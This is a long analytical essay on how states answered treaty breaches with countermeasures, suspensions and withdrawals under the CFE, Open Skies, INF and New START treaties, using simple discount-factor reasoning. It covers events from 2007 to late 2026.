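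The 2009 cable had classed these steps as countermeasures, and the allies did not describe them as a suspension of the treaty under Article 60. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that the law permits in response to another state's unlawful act. They must be proportionate, be directed only at the violator, and end when the violation does. By using them, the allies avoided having to prove a material breach or agree to end anything. In practice, the steps amounted to a targeted suspension, since each ally stopped performing some duties towards Russia but kept performing them towards everyone else.

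Britain said it hoped the measures would encourage Russia to return to its obligations, but Russia never did. One reason may be that the allies had withheld what Russia wanted least from the treaty. They still observed the ceilings on their own weapons and, according to the Jamestown Foundation, planned to keep telling Russia voluntarily about significant changes in their forces. Belarus, Russia's close military partner, was also still entitled to the withheld data and could have passed it on secretly.

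Russia also had little reason to fear that NATO, if freed from the ceilings, would build thousands more tanks. Reciprocity deters a state only if its partners want to do what the agreement forbids, and the allies were reducing their forces in those years. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016), the number of British tanks fell by 23 per cent between 2009 and 2016, and the number of combat aircraft by 37 per cent. The United States had 61 tanks in Europe in 2015 and still only 108 in 2016.

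### What the targeted measures preserved

Limiting the response to Russia kept the treaty working for the other 29 parties. In 2016 Britain was still publishing those parties' holdings, though Russia's had been unavailable since 2007. Russia could also return easily, because the allies would resume exchanging information with it as soon as it did the same.

The 2011 measures did much less for the countries with Russian troops on their soil. McCausland, writing for the Carnegie Council, says that any arms control agreement among many states implies that the security of each matters equally, whatever its size. But the measures answered only Russia's failure to provide data and accept inspections. As the Jamestown Foundation points out, they did not address Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova. After its August 2008 war with Georgia, Russia had recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and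 South Ossetia as independent states, and it now claimed that their governments had consented to its troops. Azerbaijan, which had its own quarrel with Armenia, observed that the treaty had failed to prevent aggression in the South Caucasus.

NATO could use the countermeasures to respond in kind to a missed data exchange, but not to the presence of Russian troops in Moldova. A stronger response would have required retaliation.

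### The allied suspension of 2023

Russia gave notice on 9 June 2023 that it would leave the CFE Treaty altogether, and did so on 7 November. It cited NATO's enlargement and called the accession of Finland, which borders Russia, "the last straw". When it withdrew, Russia had been waging a full-scale war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty, for more than twenty months.

On 7 November, the day Russia left, the main NATO members announced that they would suspend the whole treaty, including the ceilings. In its notice, the United States accepted that the treaty gave Russia a right to withdraw, and once Russia had left, it had no treaty duties to breach. The suspension therefore released the allies only from their promises to one another and to the other remaining members.

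Most therefore relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention instead of Article 60. Under Article 62, a state may suspend a treaty if circumstances essential to its consent have changed in a way that nobody foresaw and that radically transforms its remaining duties. The United States argued that nobody would have signed the treaty without Russia in it. Germany said that its duties had become largely one-sided and had lost "their most substantial reward".

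Members could also now lose more by staying in the treaty. Suppose that a member gains 4 a year from the compliance of the parties other than Russia. While it wants no more weapons than the treaty allows, it loses nothing by accepting the ceilings, so it is better off staying. If war makes extra forces worth 6 a year, it loses more from the ceilings than it gains from the treaty, and it will suspend. A safer country, for which extra forces are worth only 3, would rather stay. The United States cited this need for freedom in its notice, saying that suspension was urgent so that it could take all necessary measures for its own and its allies' security.

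The allies agreed to suspend the treaty but not on how quickly the law let them do it. Bulgaria claimed special urgency and suspended it within a day. The United States and Britain gave 30 days' notice, Canada gave three months, and Germany and Denmark gave 150 days. Poland did not send its notice until June 2024, and Spain until July, so distance from Russia alone does not explain the differences. Domestic procedures probably explain some of them. Turkey, for example, said it had to complete its own before the suspension could take effect.

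Belarus is the only state that cites Article 60 in the official record. On 30 October 2023 it suspended the CFE Treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic alone and promised to keep observing it towards everyone else. Poland objected. Less than eight months later, Belarus announced that it had suspended the treaty without limiting the suspension to particular states.

Kazakhstan announced in December 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, leaving Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine as the only parties with no recorded suspension. The treaty still exists, and several governments said they had suspended it instead of leaving so that they could return if circumstances changed.

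### Matching restrictions on flights

Open Skies made it easier than the CFE Treaty did to answer a violation proportionately, because a host could shorten another country's flights, close an airfield to them or ban them. The dispute with Russia began over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the Georgian regions that had also complicated the CFE Treaty. The Open Skies rules forbade flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a state outside the treaty. From 2010 Russia applied this rule to its borders with the two regions, on the ground that they were independent states that had not joined. The United States and other members regarded both as part of Georgia, which had joined, so they held that the rule did not apply. The treaty had no procedure for deciding whether a territory was a state.

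In 2012 Georgia barred all Russian observation flights from its airspace and stopped its own flights over Russia. This went further than the Russian ban, which covered only a narrow strip. The treaty's parties had to agree unanimously each year on how to distribute flights, and the dispute prevented agreement for 2018. Georgia's ban on one country's aircraft thus contributed to all 34 members losing their regular quota flights for the year. Russia offered in 2018 to lift its restriction if Georgia accepted Russian flights again, but the two had not reached a settlement by the end of 2020.

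A dispute over Kaliningrad stayed narrower. Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, separate from the rest of the country. In 2014 Russia limited each observation flight there to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation. The Heritage Foundation (2020) explains that flights could still observe any part of Kaliningrad, but one flight could not cover all of it. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*, American officials said that full coverage needed about twice the distance and that the treaty gave Russia no right to set such a limit.

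In 2017 the United States responded by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, which is also remote and heavily militarised, and by no longer letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. These countermeasures were close to ideal because they resembled the Russian restriction in kind and size, affected no other member, and could end quickly. American officials said they would reverse them if Russia came back into compliance (RFE/RL 2017).

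From 1 January 2018, Russia reduced the number of air bases that American observation flights could use, and presented this as a response to American restrictions on Russian flights, according to The Moscow Times (2017). As in the shackling dispute of 1942, each government thought it was answering a breach by the other.

The matching restrictions may nevertheless have had some effect. An American official told the Senate in September 2018 that Russia had resolved one violation and might resolve another, though not the one over Kaliningrad. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States make a joint flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, the first to exceed the limit since 2014. Davis finds the motive unclear but says Russia may have wanted to influence Washington's debate about leaving the treaty. If so, the threat of an American exit had more effect than the limits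 over Hawaii. Either way, the restrictions did not stop the treaty from working. Regular flights resumed in 2019, although that year Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a military exercise, citing safety.

### The American exit and the Russian one

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave Open Skies in six months unless Russia returned to full compliance. It complained that Russia was restricting flights and using the pictures to choose targets for precision weapons. The Strategist's *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign policy decay under Trump* calls the targeting complaint hollow, because Russia already had satellites with better cameras.

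America's allies agreed that Russia was violating the Open Skies Treaty but disagreed with the US decision to leave it. Ten NATO members and two partner countries issued a joint statement regretting the decision and promising to stay in the treaty. No other party suggested that the violations were serious enough to endanger it. The United States left on 22 November 2020 despite this pressure and the opposition of the president-elect, Joe Biden, as Reif and Bugos (2020) reported in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*.

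The American exit was a poorly targeted response to Russia because it ended American flights over Russia but still let Russian aircraft fly over American forces in Europe. In October the remaining members agreed on flights for 2021, and Russia shifted to Europe the flights it would have made over the United States.

Russia saw a different imbalance, because the Europeans could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to the United States, which no longer had to accept Russian flights. In November 2020 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked the remaining members to confirm in writing that they would not share the data with the United States and would allow flights over American bases on their territory.

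In *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Graef describes what followed. Russia submitted its proposal to the treaty's commission in Vienna, which was due to discuss it in late January. But on 22 December Russia demanded legally binding acceptance by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused, though they were willing to keep talking. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it was starting the withdrawal process.

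A written guarantee might not have reassured Russia much. Governments close their airspace openly, but they can show a photograph to an ally and leave little evidence. Russia could not expect to detect such a breach, so neither reciprocity nor reputation would have done much to prevent it. Excluding one state from a treaty's benefits works only if the other members do not pass those benefits on to it.

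Russia might have left anyway, since it had already stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made foreign flights almost impossible. But Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, argues that Russia's exit was neither immediate nor inevitable, and attributes it to politics and to concern that the United States would keep receiving data through its allies. Russian officials also said they would reconsider if the United States came back.

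As a candidate, Biden had condemned the American exit. In March 2021, however, the State Department told allies that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the "wrong message". It was weighing America's reputation for resolve against the treaty's benefits. Rejoining would also have required either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a legally doubtful way around it. On 27 May the administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal three weeks later and left on 18 December 2021.

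The other 32 members kept the treaty but lost much of its benefit. Almost a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had been over Russia and Belarus. NATO members do not fly over one another, so they had few places left to observe. Sweden stopped leasing its aircraft to members that had none, and at the end of 2021 the parties had still not agreed on the next year's flights.

### How long the answers took

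| Act | Answer | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia stops performing the CFE Treaty, December 2007 | Allies stop data and inspections towards Russia, November 2011 | Almost 4 years |
| Russia bars flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, 2010 | Georgia bars Russian flights, 2012 | About 2 years |
| Russia limits flights over Kaliningrad, 2014 | United States limits flights over Hawaii, 2017 | About 3 years |
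| United States limits Russian flights, 2017 | Russia limits American use of its air bases, January 2018 | Months |
| United States leaves Open Skies, November 2020 | Russia starts its own withdrawal, January 2021 | Under 2 months |
| Russia leaves the CFE Treaty, November 2023 | Main NATO members announce full suspension | Same day |

The need to agree within NATO explains the longest delay, but Georgia and the United States also took years when acting alone. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States first tried to resolve its complaints through the Open Skies commission and in direct talks with Russia. In 2023 the allies could respond at once because the 150 days' notice Russia had to give allowed them time to prepare. A notice period can therefore help the other members of a treaty coordinate, provided that the violator gives notice.

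### Whether anyone paid with its reputation

Russia's refusal to carry out the CFE Treaty did not stop the United States from making another arms agreement with it. In April 2010, while the allies were still sending Russia data and getting none back, the two countries signed a new treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. According to the 2009 cable, Rose Gottemoeller and Anatoly Antonov discussed the CFE dispute informally while they were negotiating the nuclear treaty. The American decision to sign fits Downs and Jones's view that states have separate reputations for separate agreements, since Russia's complaints about the flank limits and NATO's enlargement gave little reason to expect cheating on long-range missiles.

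Russia may have suffered a consequence closer to the original breach. It wanted a new treaty on European security, and Witkowsky and colleagues found it hard to imagine NATO governments tackling the proposal without an agreed way forward on the CFE Treaty. But those governments had other reasons to be wary of a plan that might weaken NATO, so their reluctance is too ambiguous to count as a measured loss of reputation.

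The United States faced no obvious penalty for leaving Open Skies either. Its allies expressed regret but did not reduce their military cooperation with it in response. Russia demanded stricter terms, asking for new guarantees from the European governments that had stayed in the treaty.

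## The INF Treaty: a suspected breach, a slow response and the end of a ban

NATO responded slowly to Russia under the CFE Treaty partly because its members had to agree. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was mainly a bargain between Washington and Moscow, so the United States could answer a Russian breach alone. Even so, the United States took more than ten years from first suspecting a Russian missile to suspend the treaty.

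### What the treaty banned

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, during the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

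Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles and could return at short notice for years afterwards. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, the yearly limit was 20 inspections for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Inspectors could visit only sites that the treaty designated, so they had little chance of finding a new missile elsewhere. The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). After that, each government relied on satellites and other intelligence. It could also take complaints to the Special Verification Commission, where the two sides could talk but nobody could impose a decision.

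### A missile tested in two halves

The dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement of November 2018, explained how American intelligence thought Russia had hidden the breach. The treaty let a country test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on a ship or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could appear legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both tests involved the same missile.

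Coats said that development probably began in the mid-2000s and that the first tests took place later that decade. American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, according to press reports summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). They raised the matter with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly found Russia in violation, without naming the missile or giving its evidence.

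Russia denied the accusation and asked for more information. Coats thought it wanted to learn how the United States had detected the missile. Evidence that would convince outsiders of secret cheating may also help the cheat hide it better next time. In private, the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. It did not name the missile in public until November 2017, when Christopher Ford, a White House official, did so in a speech, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

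The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 but settled nothing. Russia apparently began deploying the missile in December 2016. In November 2018 it publicly admitted that the 9M729 existed. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, called it an upgraded version of a legal missile and said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range.

The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) lists three accusations that Russia made in turn against the United States. Russia objected to American armed drones, which it regarded as cruise missiles, and to the ballistic missiles the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. It also objected to the Mk-41 launcher, which the United States had installed on land in Romania to fire defensive interceptors. This third accusation was the most plausible, because American warships use the same type of launcher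 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Coats called the accusations false.

### Sixty days, then six months

In December 2017 the Trump administration adopted a strategy of continuing to negotiate, penalising companies that had worked on the 9M729, and starting research on an American ground-launched missile without breaking the treaty. It promised to stop the research and the penalties if Russia complied. But on 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing both the Russian violation and China's absence from it.

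On 4 December the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, formally declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. The Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice, but the United States is not a party to it.

At a last meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach 500 kilometres. In return, the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused because an inspection could not establish how far the missile would fly, and they insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers. Russia still showed foreign military attachés a canister for the missile, but NATO governments sent nobody.

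On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Putin announced Russia's suspension the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

### How long was the lag?

The detection lag depends on when one thinks the breach began and what counts as a response. The table applies the earlier condition, δ^k ≥ 0.5, with a period of one year.

| Start of the breach | Response | Lag in years | Lowest δ at which Russia complies |
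|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious activity, 2008 | If the US had suspended at its public finding, July 2014 | About 6 | 0.89 |
| First suspicious activity, 2008 | Actual US suspension, February 2019 | About 10.5 | 0.94 |
| First deployment, December 2016 | Actual US suspension, February 2019 | A little over 2 | 0.73 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.91 would have complied if it had expected the United States to suspend the treaty in 2014, but not if it had expected the suspension to come in 2019. More than four years of the delay came after Washington was sure enough to accuse Russia in public.

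The last row may be the fairest, because a missile that is still in testing costs money and gives its owner little military advantage. On that view, American intelligence performed well. It noticed the problem about eight years before Russia deployed the missile, and the United States could have had a response ready by then.

All these figures assume that Russia would be worse off once both sides stopped complying, with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Suppose that Russia expected 4, because it wanted the missiles badly and doubted that American ones would follow. The condition would then be

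δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2,

which is impossible, since δ cannot exceed 1. Russia would have cheated however quickly the United States responded.

Coats believed Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty, and as early as 2007 Putin had complained that it bound Russia while other countries were building the missiles it banned. Russia could have left openly on six months' notice, but it chose to cheat in secret. Coats thought the purpose was to keep the United States constrained while Russia built its force. If he was right, Russia valued American restraint, but not enough to give up the missile.

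### Why the United States waited

Before the treaty, the United States could make a much stronger threat. In 1979 NATO agreed to station new American missiles in Europe while Washington negotiated with Moscow about Soviet ones. According to NTI, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, but agreed in January 1985 to resume negotiations. The United States destroyed those missiles under the treaty, so in 2014 it had nothing similar to deploy.

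This explains less of the delay than it seems to. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Tomahawk had been in service since the 1980s. The Pentagon did not begin its research until late 2017, and it adapted the missile in less than two years. The test also gave some support to Russia's complaint about Romania, because the launcher was a Mk-41, although American officials said the ones in Romania were set up differently.

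A bigger obstacle was finding somewhere to put the missiles. Few of the important targets in Russia lie within 5,500 kilometres of American soil, so a matching deployment needed another country's consent. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said the alliance had no intention of placing new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe and "will not mirror what Russia does". A group of senators had already proposed blocking money for a new missile until the administration named an ally willing to host it. Unlike the victim in the simple model, the United States would have lost something by answering in kind, because it would have started a quarrel among its allies.

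The violation also did not seem urgent. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told the Senate in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The United States already had missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. Adding land-based ones would have helped little in Europe, and leaving the treaty would have freed Russia to deploy as many 9M729s as it liked. The Obama administration therefore tried to bring Russia back into compliance, and the Trump administration did the same for almost two years.

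The ban became less valuable to Washington over time because of China's missiles. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would violate it if China were a member. This gave the United States a reason to leave apart from Russia's breach, which makes the exit harder to interpret as reciprocity. A purely reciprocal response would have ended if Russia had destroyed the 9M729, as Pompeo's notice promised. But Trump's announcement in October had also cited China, whose missiles Russia could do nothing about. Russian leaders could reasonably have doubted that scrapping the 9M729 would save the treaty, which would have weakened any incentive the 60-day notice gave them.

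### A moratorium and what replaced it

Russia said in 2019 that it would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges as long as the United States did not, and it asked NATO to make the same promise. NATO refused because, it said, Russia had already deployed the 9M729. A freeze would have left those missiles in place and kept American ones out.

For several years the United States tested missiles but stationed none abroad. In April 2024 the army took its new Typhon system, which fires Tomahawks from trailer-mounted launchers, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced that an American unit with the same weapons would begin rotating through Germany in 2026.

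In November 2024, before it renounced its moratorium, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (2025), the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis and two colleagues put the missile's probable range with several warheads at around 3,500 kilometres. The moratorium covered only deployment, so Russia could argue that it had kept its word.

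On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that it no longer felt bound by its self-imposed moratorium on deploying mid- and short-range missiles. It complained that its initiatives had "not met reciprocity", as Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia lifts ban on mid- and short-range missile deployment* (2025) reports, and cited the missiles planned for Germany, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). Nearly three months later Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Another Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, Ryabkov's figure of 480 kilometres for the missile's range is wrong.

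In December 2025, Lewis and colleagues used satellite pictures to identify a former airfield near Krichev, in eastern Belarus, as the likely base for Oreshnik missiles. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of a Russian brigade equipped with the missiles were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026) compared competing claims about details that were still in dispute in late November. Belarus does not deny hosting the system. Its foreign minister told an Indian television channel that month that it was a forced response to militarisation in the European Union, as Mironov (2026) reported for the Russian state news site Vesti.

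The American unit that Russia had named as a reason never reached Germany. By May 2026 the Trump administration had "effectively shelved" the plan, and Germany had already asked in July 2025 to buy its own Typhon launchers (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). In June 2026 the Pentagon blocked a sale of Tomahawks to Germany, according to a Politico report cited in RBC-Ukraine's *US halts Tomahawk missile deal with Germany amid Russia concerns* (2026). On 9 July the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, announced that the two governments had agreed on a sale after all and that Germany would station the missiles on its own soil (ABC News, *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says*, 2026). By November some French officials were worried that German long-range weapons might escalate a conflict with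 Russia, according to a Financial Times report discussed in hartpunkt's *Europäische Deep-Strike-Fähigkeiten und die Frage der nuklearen Eskalation* (2026).

Russia had thus responded to a deployment that did not happen. A state that waits for its rival to deploy missiles is at a disadvantage for a time, but responding to a planned deployment may remove the rival's reason to cancel it.

### Did the threat of a matching exit restrain Russia?

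The threat of an American exit did not stop Russia from developing, testing or deploying the 9M729, and in response to the 60-day notice Russia only offered to display it. By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the missiles. At most, the threat persuaded Russia to hide the missile, which may have slowed the programme. Russia had kept the treaty for about twenty years before the suspicious tests began, but it had little money for new missiles in the 1990s, so reciprocity may not explain that compliance either.

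After the treaty ended, each side held back on missile deployments in Europe for about five years. This looks like reciprocity without a treaty, but both also had other reasons. Russia's Oreshnik missile may not have been ready, and the United States had no European host for its missiles until Germany agreed in 2024.

The blocked sale of June 2026 offers a better example. American officials feared that Russia would retaliate if they put precision missiles in the middle of Europe, according to the Politico report quoted in NV's *Pentagon may cancel Tomahawk sale to Germany to placate Moscow*. The expected response did influence this decision, though only for a few weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany* reports that Merz had given a different explanation in May for the loss of the American unit, blaming stocks depleted by the wars in Iran and Ukraine.

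### Who thought worse of whom

Russia's reputation suffered most in the US Congress. Members called for a halt to nuclear reductions until Russia complied, and Mattis warned that the violation could erode "all current and future arms control agreements". Yet this distrust did not stop the United States from extending its treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons in February 2021, just as distrust over the Krasnoyarsk radar had not prevented another agreement.

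NATO governments' rejection of the moratorium comes closest to the evidence needed to answer Brewster's criticism, which is a case where other states turned down a deal because of a breach. The evidence is still imperfect, because even a country with a clean record would have found it hard to persuade others to accept a freeze that left only its own missiles in place.

Governments outside the dispute showed little interest in punishing either side. In December 2018 the United Nations General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution supporting the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. One would expect fewer votes for the resolution if the violation had badly damaged Russia's reputation, and more if Trump's announcement had done the same to the United States.

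The United States suffered little for leaving. Its allies had feared an arms race, and in November 2018 Coats travelled to Brussels to explain a decision that Trump had already announced, as Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reports. The following month NATO's foreign ministers publicly blamed Russia, declaring that it was violating the treaty, whereas two years later they regretted the American exit from Open Skies. The evidence that the United States had shared and the 60 days it gave Russia to comply probably contributed to the difference. In 2024 Germany agreed to host weapons that the treaty had banned, which suggests that it still trusted the United States on arms.

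### For and against leaving

Defenders of the exit argued that the treaty had come to bind only the United States. Thomas Shannon, a senior American diplomat, said in 2017 that it was "unacceptable" for one side to comply while the other did not. In their view, if Washington had stayed, Russia would have kept its missiles, and both Russia and anyone else thinking of cheating on an arms treaty would have learned that a breach had no consequences. They also argued that ground-launched missiles in Asia would be useful against China.

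Opponents of US withdrawal agreed that Russia was cheating but thought that leaving the treaty rewarded it. Russia could now deploy its missiles openly and in any number, while the United States had no missile ready and no ally asking for one. The United States could have threatened the same targets from ships and aircraft without leaving the treaty. By withdrawing first, it also let Moscow present itself as the injured party, as the Russian foreign ministry was still doing in 2025.

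In Europe, events have so far supported opponents of the exit, which achieved little as a response to Russia. By late 2026 Russia had Oreshniks in Belarus and, by Ukraine's account, had used the 9M729 in war, while the American unit meant for Germany had never arrived. Staying in the treaty might not have prevented any of this, since Russia had built the 9M729 while the ban was in force. In Asia the defenders of the exit have the better case. The United States has kept a Typhon system in the Philippines and took one to Japan for training in September 2025. The treaty would have allowed neither, so leaving it did free the United States to compete with China.

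## New START: mirrored suspension and limits kept without a treaty

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in April 2010. It took effect in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. For its last three years the two countries carried out almost none of its verification measures, but both said they were keeping to its limits. Neither has visibly exceeded those limits since it expired. New START is therefore a rare test of how long reciprocity can last without verification, and then without a treaty.

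### What each side could count

New START allowed each country 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and 1,550 warheads on them, counting each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. It also allowed 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. According to FAS's *The Aftermath*, this limit kept either side from holding many spare launchers that it could quickly bring into service.

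Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how the treaty provided that information. Twice a year, each country declared its totals and the number of warheads on the missiles at each base. In between, it sent notices when a missile or launcher moved or changed status, so the other side knew, for example, to subtract a submarine's warheads when it went into long maintenance.

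Each country also had to accept 18 inspections a year, as Ukrinform's *U.S. says Russia's suspension of new START treaty "invalid"* reports. In up to ten of them, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. Suppose that one missile in five carried more warheads than its owner had declared. A single random check would have a 20 per cent chance of finding one. Ten checks would have a chance of

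1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

so inspectors would probably discover cheating on that scale within a year.

### The suspension of 2023

The two countries agreed to halt inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States offered to resume them in 2022, but Russia refused an American inspection that August. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He accused the United States of trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, according to The Washington Times (2023). Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

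On 14 March the United States told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid, as it had in 2007 when Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. It then withheld its own performance under New START in steps that the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as proportionate and reversible.

| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
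| Numerical limits | Said it would keep them | Kept them |
| Twice-yearly data | Stopped in February 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
| Notices about missiles and launchers | Stopped in February 2023 | Withheld from 1 June 2023 |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked inspectors' visas on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry (data that missiles transmit in test flights) | Refused to meet to arrange the exchange | Withheld from 1 June 2023 |
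| Advance notice of missile launches | Kept | Kept, under a separate 1988 agreement |

Russia's suspension was mainly a linkage penalty, since its chief complaint was American support for Ukraine. An analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that Russia chose suspension over withdrawal so that it could offer to comply again in return for American concessions. The penalty failed, as the United States went on arming Ukraine.

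Russia lost little by ending inspections and data exchanges. It had not asked to inspect an American base since February 2020, and ending inspections kept American officials away from Russian bases during a war. Russia could also learn more from public sources than the United States could. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who estimate nuclear forces for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that they are less confident about Russia's forces than about those of more open countries such as the United States. Withholding the same data therefore hurt the United States more than Russia.

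The numerical limits were worth more to Russia, because abandoning them would have encouraged the United States to load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Both countries also had good reason to keep notifying each other of launches, which reduces the danger that one will mistake a test for an attack.

The United States matched Russia's breach but kept to the limits, because it wanted Russia to do the same. It took about one month to withhold data and three to withhold the rest, whereas NATO had taken almost four years to respond over the CFE Treaty. Russia still did not resume its duties. As with the CFE Treaty, it could manage without what the other side was withholding.

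Without data and inspections, the State Department could not be sure that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The department concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024 but may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. It judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security.

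### An offer without an answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that Trump called this "a good idea" but told The New York Times in January 2026 that "if it expires, it expires". Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had still not formally replied when the treaty ended. Kristensen and colleagues cite a later statement by Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, that Washington had rejected the offer.

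For a few days, the two sides seemed to have reached a private understanding. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had discussed one with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. One source said both countries would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty. A US official said the understanding would have to be "a handshake", and two sources said both presidents still had to approve it.

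The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start talks soon. But he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to Fortune (2026). RFE/RL's *New START* reports that on 17 February Yeaw denied any agreement to observe the limits and said that the United States was no longer bound by them. If the negotiators did shake hands on a deal, their governments disagreed within two weeks about what, if anything, they had promised.

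Russia's position was clearer. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Russia was publicly promising reciprocity, although the United States had made no matching promise.

The six months reportedly discussed in Abu Dhabi would have ended in early August. By then the two governments were not holding talks, and Russia saw no point in making new proposals, according to a source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026).

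Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set no date or limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Jeffrey Lewis notes in *The 700 Club* (2026) that only the promise of a dialogue was new. The three countries, together with Britain and France, had already declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought.

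### What is known about the forces

DeCamp reported in late September no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. This is fairly strong evidence that neither added launchers, because new silos and submarines are hard to hide, but weak evidence about warheads, because outsiders could easily miss an increase.

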